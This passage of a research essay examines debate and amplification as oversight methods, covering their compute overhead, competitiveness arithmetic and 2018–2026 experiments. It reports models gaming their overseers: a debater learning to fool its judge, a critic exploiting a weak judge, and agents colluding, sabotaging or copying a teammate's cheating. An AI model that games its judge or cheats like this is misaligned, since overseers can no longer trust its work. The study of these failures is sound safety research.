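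## How much more does the aligned system cost?

Even when amplification and debate work, developers who use them spend computation and human time that a careless rival doesn't. The competitiveness standard allows for a small overhead. The effect of this overhead depends on its size and on whether it is one-time or ongoing.

### What developers and users pay for

Human judgments are the most obvious expense, and developers pay for most of them during training. Developers can reduce the number they need by training a model to predict the judgments, but a new generation of models may exploit new errors in the predictor, so developers will probably have to collect fresh judgments for each generation.

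Training also takes more computation. Debate needs a critic and a judge as well as the model that answers, and the judge has more text to read. Amplification runs several copies of the model to produce each training answer. Developers pay for this extra computation once per model and can spread the expense over everyone who uses it.

After training, debate adds computation each time it is used. Using a trained debater's opening answer without a debate adds none, but the company with the sealed datacentre has its debaters argue over every answer and action. If the answer, the critique and the verdict each took the same amount of computation, a checked answer would take three times as much as an unchecked one. It would also arrive later.

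Distillation can add a less visible disadvantage. If the fast model is slightly worse than the slow system it learned from, all its decisions suffer a little, even though computing costs don't rise.

The theorems about debate show that the judge may need to read only a few dozen bits, but the measure Brown-Cohen and colleagues use doesn't limit how much the debaters write. Debaters can sometimes write less if the judge reads more. Suppose a circuit has a million gates arranged in 1,000 layers. If Alice writes out every gate's output, the transcript has about a million bits and the judge reads 23 of them. If the debaters instead trace one path back through the circuit, taking turns to point at the input that they say determines each gate's output, the transcript has only about 1,000 bits, but the judge reads all of it. Either way, the debaters have to know what the gates output, so their work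 still grows with the computation. None of these results limits how much ability is lost in distillation.

### When a small cost grows

A handicap does much more harm if it slows growth than if it applies only once, as in the earlier invented example of a 99-to-1 lead. In that example, a one-off twofold handicap cuts people's lead to 49.5 to 1, and the ratio then stays the same if both sides grow equally fast.

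Now remove the handicap, and suppose that the unaligned side doubles its resources every year while the aligned side grows 5% more slowly, at 0.95 doublings a year. The time until the two sides are equal is

log₂(starting lead) ÷ (difference in doublings per year).

A lead of 99 to 1 is about 6.6 doublings. The aligned side loses 0.05 of a doubling each year, so its rival catches up after about 133 years. If the aligned side grows half as fast as its rival, the rival catches up after about 13 years.

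The one-off handicap sets people back by exactly one doubling. Adding it to the slower growth brings parity forward from 133 years to 113 with the 5% penalty, and from 13 to 11 with the 50% penalty. A smaller starting lead matters much more. At 3 to 1, people would reach parity in about 32 years with the 5% penalty and about three with the 50% penalty.

A recurring cost doesn't necessarily slow growth. If every answer costs three times as much but investors keep expanding the aligned side's computing power at the usual rate, the aligned side stays behind by the same factor. The gap keeps growing when people reinvest what their AI earns, because expensive or inferior answers leave them less to reinvest. It also keeps growing if models help to build their successors, because an aligned model that does research at half speed delays the next model, which then starts its own research late.

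Overhead may also rise as tasks get harder. If the arguments people need to check lengthen faster than the model's own reasoning, a method that doubles the cost of training today's model might multiply the cost of training the next one by five.

### How far behind would a slower developer be?

Algorithms keep improving, so a developer can make up for overhead by waiting. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They put many benchmarks on one scale, then measured how much ability additional computation adds by comparing Llama models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of computation. They attributed the rest of the progress among leading models to better algorithms, in which they included better data.

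At that rate of sixfold growth per year, the delay in years is the logarithm of the overhead divided by the logarithm of 6. A twofold overhead causes a delay of about 4.6 months, and a tenfold overhead about 15 months. Because the rival keeps improving, the aligned developer stays that far behind for as long as the overhead lasts.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, depending on which Llama models they used. When they looked at the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was ninefold.

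*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much slower progress when training small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these are about a 44-fold reduction in six years, or not quite twofold a year. The models may have been too small to show the full benefit, because many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

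Developers can also buy more computation. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. If the computation available for training also grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, training effectively becomes 24 times more powerful each year. The same overhead then puts a developer fewer months behind:

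| Assumed progress per year | Delay from a twofold overhead | Delay from a tenfold overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (small models, Patel and Han) | 13 months | 44 months |
| 6-fold (main estimate, Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 9-fold (most efficient algorithms, Ho and colleagues) | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| 24-fold (6-fold from algorithms, 4-fold from computation) | 2.6 months | 8.7 months |

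These conversions assume that both developers can afford the same amount of computation and that better algorithms help aligned training as much as ordinary training. They also assume that progress is steady and equally fast for small and large training runs, and that the overhead multiplies the whole cost of training.

The last assumption is probably too pessimistic for debate. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and gets rewards. Debate changes only the second stage. If reinforcement learning accounted for a fifth of the total cost and debate doubled it, the total would rise by 20%. At sixfold progress a year, that would delay the aligned system by about five weeks.

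Progress hasn't been steady, either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse how badly 13 OpenAI models predict text after pretraining. Their measure of this fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer whose model scored 0.011 worse would have been six months behind at the old pace but less than a month behind at the new one. The measure doesn't capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, the stage where debate would add to the cost.

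Finding better algorithms takes computation, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in the abilities of Anthropic's models, but that computation may still be the most important resource for AI research. A developer who uses extra computation on debates has less for finding better algorithms, so the overhead could slow the developer's progress rather than just delay it by a fixed amount.

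### The amplification experiments of 2018

The first measurements come from the toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used to test amplification. Besides the shuffling problem, the model had to:

- work out the value of a variable at the end of a chain of assignments
- add up a function over every input that fits a pattern
- find the shortest route between two points in a network with one-way links
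- find the label belonging to a group of connected points.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compares amplification with training the same kind of model on the right answers. Amplification needed, at worst, modestly more training steps to learn the paper's five algorithmic tasks.

Iterated amplification also took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. Producing one training answer meant running the model and the stand-in for the human between three and ten times each. Christiano and colleagues trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. If they had used each answer only once, the total would have been closer to eleven times that of ordinary training. They avoided a delay by producing the answers on a separate machine while training continued.

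Asking many questions about the same material also made training about ten times faster. For example, the model processed the network of points once and then answered a batch of questions about it. Developers could do the same with a long report or a large program, but it wouldn't help with unrelated questions.

Amplification needed relatively few human judgments, though a program stood in for the human. The program had to split up or combine questions between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

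If real people had made the 24,000 judgments at ten minutes each, the work would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person. At a full day each, as in Christiano's early descriptions of amplification, it would have taken about 96 years. At $1,000 a day, that would cost $24 million, about 0.25% of what Anthropic spent on computing in three months. But Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more judgments, because a model would have to learn how people break up messy questions instead of copying a short program.

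Distillation also lost some accuracy, as the fast model always did worse than the combination it was learning to imitate. Harder questions depended on several earlier answers, so mistakes could build up. If each round of distillation spoiled one answer in 100, every question depended on two answers from the level below, and nothing corrected the errors, only about 73% of answers would be right at the fifth level, which the longest shuffles require. The actual models did well on these tasks, perhaps because they could find their own patterns instead of following the tree.

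### What recent studies report

Few studies of debate or amplification from 2025 and 2026 report the total cost of training, and fewer still use enough human judging to show what that judging would cost. The best recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, another copy, Bob, criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was correct. In the cheaper comparison method, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

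Debate needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy. Only about half of each batch trained Alice, and the rest trained Bob. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two players stable. If learning slowed in proportion to both changes, debate would take about eight times as many steps. The slowdown is rarely proportional in practice, and they give no overall multiplier in their discussion of costs.

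Alice and Bob used the same network, so each could interfere with what the other was learning. Giving them separate networks would have doubled the memory required. In early tests, a ready-made critic that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than no critic, so developers may not be able to save money by reusing an old one.

The longer transcript probably added little compute. Kenton and colleagues limited Bob to 150 words, because without a limit he won by writing at length. The judge wrote far more. Without a critic, its responses started at about 3,000 words, and it judged every solution eight times. But the method that uses less compute also needs those eight verdicts, so debate doesn't add them.

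After training, a user can use Alice's solution without running Bob or the judge, so for a model like this one, the developer bears nearly all the overhead.

Debates can also help people check answers from models that never trained for debate, but this adds a recurring cost. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to reduce that cost in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, with a stronger model answering and a weaker one judging. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, so a single critique gave most of the benefit for less computation. They didn't test whether rebuttals are worth the extra computation in training. Kenton and colleagues found that one rebuttal helped when they deliberately weakened the judge, but not with their standard judge. Developers who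 save money by using a weaker judge may therefore have to pay for longer debates.

Methods of checking that don't rely on an honest opponent tend to take more work. In the digit experiment by Guan and colleagues, the verifier had to prepare once for each procedure. After that, it could check a result faster than it could run the procedure only if the procedure used more than about seven million judgments. At 67 million, checking took an eighth of the time. The prover has to do extra work for every result it proves.

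### How much overhead is too much?

The extra training cost a careful developer can accept depends on how far ahead it is. With a six-month lead and sixfold yearly progress, it could accept an overhead of a factor of about 2.4 and still match its closest rival. If computation also grew fourfold a year, it could accept a factor of about 4.9. With a three-month lead, the limits would be about 1.6 and 2.2.

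The doubling in the 2018 experiments would fit within most of these limits. Debate might too, particularly if reinforcement learning is a small part of the total. But if people could follow an argument only if it were a million times longer than the model's own reasoning, and the debaters had to write it all out, algorithms improving sixfold a year would take almost eight years to make up the difference, which is longer than any plausible lead.

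Users will accept higher running costs for some tasks than for others. A drug company might pay three times as much for a carefully checked analysis that guides a billion-dollar trial. Someone defending a computer network against a fast attacker may not have time for even one critique. If training has made the opening answers reliable, people could use those alone when time is short and save full debates for decisions that can wait.

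A permanent loss of ability is harder to accept, because spending more or waiting longer may not remove it. Even a small loss could slow the aligned side's growth every year. Researchers haven't measured the loss on the open-ended tasks where an unaligned AI would compete with people for influence.

A rival that saves money by training without a critic could end up with a model that is better at impressing its trainers than at doing the work. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model trained this way learned to fool the judge, and its mathematics got worse as training went on. On tasks whose results are hard to check, some of the spending on debate may therefore pay for capability that a careless developer would also want.

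## What experiments with language models show

A weak judge may do better with debate than without it and still know much less than the debaters. The competitiveness standard compares people with an unaligned AI that can use everything it knows, so the number to look for is the share of the gap that debate closes:

(judge with debate − judge alone) ÷ (stronger model − judge alone).

Suppose a judge gets 60% of questions right alone and 66% after reading debates, while the stronger model would get 90%. Debate has closed only a fifth of the gap between the judge and the stronger model. This fraction is hard to interpret when the gap is small. If the stronger model would get only 62%, a gain of one point closes half the gap, and a little noise in any of the scores changes the fraction a lot.

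In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped a judge answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic questions that a weak judge could read in full. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a lone adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

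### Can a critic improve a weak judge's verdicts?

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues gave their five pairs of models 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The judges could see the whole problem. In the baseline, called consultancy, the model that produced the answer also argued for it, unopposed. In the debates, a critic read the answer, decided whether to agree, and gave reasons.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all of them is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 44%.

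In this table, "alone" means the share of problems that a model could solve by itself, and the last column gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 when debate replaced consultancy:

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
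| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | None |

With the first three pairs, judges who heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic. Debate therefore closed most or all of the gap between judge and critic in telling right answers from wrong ones. But the judge couldn't learn about flaws the critic had missed. Most of the critics' mistakes were approvals of wrong answers, and a judge who relied on the critics would approve those answers too.

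In the last two pairs, the critic was barely better than the judge at this task, if at all, so there was almost no gap to close. The judges also did less checking of their own after hearing from a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts and found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of them under consultancy, but in 16% to 31% after a critic had spoken.

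Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This would be valuable in training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't bring the same benefit as adding a critic, so the gain didn't come merely from giving the judge more to read.

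Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, add a set of mathematics problems and describe the condition as a capability threshold the judge has to reach. That threshold can't simply be skill at the task, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still gained 14 points. Whether the judge checks what the critic tells it may matter more. Both explanations are tentative because the May study had only five pairs.

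### What happens when a model trains on the verdicts?

Better verdicts don't guarantee a better model, because training rewards a model for finding whatever the judge gets wrong. The mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August tests this directly. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. Alice, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that. At her best, she solved:

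- 72.6% after training on the judge's verdicts without a critic
- 74.7% after training with Bob as the critic
- 77.3% after training on the true answers.

Kenton and colleagues measure the gap from the first of these figures to the last, and debate closed 2.1 of those 4.7 points, or 45%. If we measure from the 66.7% that the judge could solve alone, training without a critic closed 56% of the gap and debate closed 76%. The remaining 24% is a real disadvantage against a rival that trains on the true answers, but a rival can do that only on tasks where the answers are known.

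The gain from adding a critic is small, and there was only one run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the gain is, because they count repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

How long the gain lasted matters more. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic, but fell without one as she learned to fool the judge. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when a model has passed its peak, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

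A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues is relevant to Christiano's worry about the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer will score best with the trainer. They repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. Alice's skills carried over to new problems less well, and the drop was much larger when she had trained on the true answers than when she had trained to satisfy the judge. Satisfying the judge may be easier to learn than answering correctly because, they suggest, a judge has similar weaknesses whatever the question, whereas different problems need different mathematics.

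They also trained Bob to say whether Alice's solutions were right, using the true answers, and he became reasonably good at it. He improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too rarely changed its verdict. Whatever the reason, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones much more easily than he learned to convince the judge, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on the judge's verdicts.

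In another test, Alice was prompted to give wrong answers. Training overrode the prompt, and Alice's accuracy peaked at about its usual level. This is mildly encouraging, though a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal a model learned in training.

A second group trained Qwen3-30B debaters on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, as the judge. The solver's final accuracy fell between the results of training without a critic and training on the true answers. But the critic learned to exploit the judge, which began to reject many correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the group limited how long the model could reason.

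Prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates probabilities, has done worse so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained it on reading comprehension questions about long passages, with the small Llama-3.2-1B model in both roles and a stronger model in place of the human judge. The debates consistently failed to bring out truthful reasoning. The players either exploited Bob's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

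Guan and Hou argue that model size doesn't fully explain the results, because the theory describes an equilibrium that ordinary training may not reach. Their worry is reasonable, but a model this small is a poor test of it. Before training, Bob sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained Bob directly on the stronger model's verdicts about the subclaims, whereas in the original protocol his rewards come from the game.

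### Human judges and AI judges

In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they expect AI to do most of the judging. People couldn't read every attempt at a long task, so they would write the rules of the debates and audit the results. A study from October suggests that replacing human judges with AI may lose some of the benefit of debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 questions on little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or merely supported exploratory research. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

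Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a lone consultant argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still low. Five of the AI judges scored between 85% and 93% before reading any debate. Assuming Opus 4.5 would have scored 90%, debate closed only about a third of the gap between the people and the model they were judging.

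Combining verdicts raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups of people voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to confident votes. Individual verdicts from people who had read debates were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when the person rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could choose to act only on these confident verdicts, but they made up just 28% of the total.

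Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this may have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which was worse than guessing.

To put AI judges in the same position as the misinformed people, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to start from a false belief and answer from that point of view, but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Debate helped some models and not others. A judge that kept its false belief might have been following instructions rather than resisting a good argument.

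### Why the debate studies disagree

Debate seems to help most when the debaters can tell the judge something new. The judges in Khan's study couldn't see the story, so a quotation from it could settle the question. The people in the October study knew little about the topics. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so a debate could tell them little that was new, and the dishonest debater could talk them out of a right answer.

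The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. The critic can't help the judge if the gap is too small, as with two of the pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested. A judge that is too far behind may not be able to follow the argument, which could be what happened to Gemma. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best with a moderate gap, but they didn't vary the gap deliberately, and people benefited even though they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters.

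The studies also compare debate with different baselines. In some, including the October study, researchers assign the answer the consultant has to defend. A consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is a bad adviser, which makes debate look better by comparison. In the May study, consultants argued for their own answers, so its gains are harder to dismiss.

Some studies measure the judge and others measure the model it trains, and one can improve while the other declines. In the experiment with the Llama judge, the verdicts got worse while the solutions got better. The solutions matter more for the competitiveness standard because people would use them. But if the judge's verdicts keep getting worse, the solutions may eventually stop improving.

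Whether a critic seems to help may also depend on how researchers improve it. One group imitated training by generating up to 20 attempts and choosing the best. Adding a critic improved the solutions, but choosing better critiques added little. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that the critic had to keep learning alongside Alice. Training can teach a critic something new, whereas choosing among 20 critiques is limited to what the model could already write.

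### Dividing up the work

Early trials of decomposition had modest results. Ought, a nonprofit research group, had people work on questions in small pieces, so that each person saw only part of the problem. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short sections and then summarising the summaries. A person could check one step without reading the whole book, but most of the finished summaries were worse than summaries written by people.

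In 2026, teams of AI agents, models that use tools and work for long periods with little supervision, divided up much larger jobs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with only occasional high-level directions from a researcher. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. The agents' version, written for the proof checker Lean, contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

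Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which statements depended on which. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could use the map to find a statement that was ready to prove.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. They reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, which is a little over three years of work by one agent. They did so without the special platform or any direction from a researcher, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first. But the team had a head start, because it received a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 smaller results that the first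 team had already proved.

Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, took on an even longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups identifies the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in one published argument and proved that part another way.

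These projects are evidence against the view that highly skilled work can't be divided among many limited workers. Wentworth doubted that an organisation would improve by growing, but a team of 1,000 finished much faster than a team of dozens, although the larger team also had a newer model and the head start. The projects also support part of his argument. The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because of poor coordination, and in both projects mathematicians had already worked out the main steps of the proof. The agents had to fill in an enormous amount of detail, but they didn't have to work out how to divide up an unsolved problem.

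Both teams also had a proof checker, which people overseeing ordinary plans lack. If each of the 29,500 theorems independently had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the whole proof would have only about a 5% chance of being free of mistakes. Lean removes this problem by rejecting any step that doesn't follow. The agents don't have to be honest or even very competent, as long as someone eventually submits a proof that passes. People still have to check that the agents proved the right statement, which Anthropic did by comparing it with the one in Lean's main public library.

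Someone overseeing a plan to buy land around a port can't run a program to confirm that a shipping company will keep its promises, or that the plan will leave the buyer in a good position in five years. A mistake in one part of the plan may therefore go unnoticed while other agents build on it.

Breaking work into small steps doesn't make up for the lack of a critic. When Kenton and colleagues required Alice to write her solutions as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training without a critic. They suspect that following the format took up capacity she needed for the mathematics.

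### When agents copy one another's mistakes

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Agents work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, exchanging clear requests and answers, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals. This is fairly good news for amplification, in which each helper receives a question and returns an answer.

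But helpers can also learn to cheat by seeing others get away with it. Sumer Vaid reported in November 2026 that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Christiano worried that harmful ideas might spread through a hypothetical tree of 10^100 people, and Vaid's result suggests that bad behaviour can spread among far fewer participants. On a Lean project, an agent that had learned to cheat this way still couldn't get a false proof accepted. If the only check is another model's approval, a single mistaken approval could do much more damage.

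Copies of one model may also be bad at correcting each other's honest mistakes. In the October study, Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts after reading a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed several models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

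The mixed panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. The result still matters for amplification, whose helpers are all copies of the same model. Developers could try different models, though these may share many mistakes if they learned from similar data.

### Knowledge the experimenters couldn't check

No experiment has yet tested whether debate or decomposition can bring out knowledge that the experimenters couldn't check. In every debate study, the researchers had an answer key that the judge couldn't see. They ran programs against test cases, compared answers to logic puzzles with stored solutions, or asked about facts they already knew. They needed the key to calculate how much of the gap debate closed.

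Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to find out which versions of debate worked. Without it, they couldn't have seen that accuracy collapsed when Bob's critiques had no word limit. Developers training a model on questions they couldn't check might see only that Bob was winning more often.

These experiments also could not distinguish between the two reporters in the diamond example, because the reporters differ only on questions where the model has better information than the people who write the answer key.

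Kenton and colleagues suggest studying tasks without clear answers, such as open-ended research, by training smaller models and treating a more powerful model's answers as correct. This approach would extend the tests to more realistic work. But it would measure agreement with the more powerful model, including its mistakes, and it couldn't be used to test the most powerful model available.

Forecasts might be a closer test, because nobody can check them when they are made. Researchers could have debaters argue about how many containers a port will handle next year and record the judge's estimate. Once the true number was known, they could compare that estimate with the stronger model's private forecast and calculate how much of the gap between judge and model the debate had closed. This test wouldn't cover facts that never come to light, such as whether an adviser has been quietly manipulating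 the person it advises.
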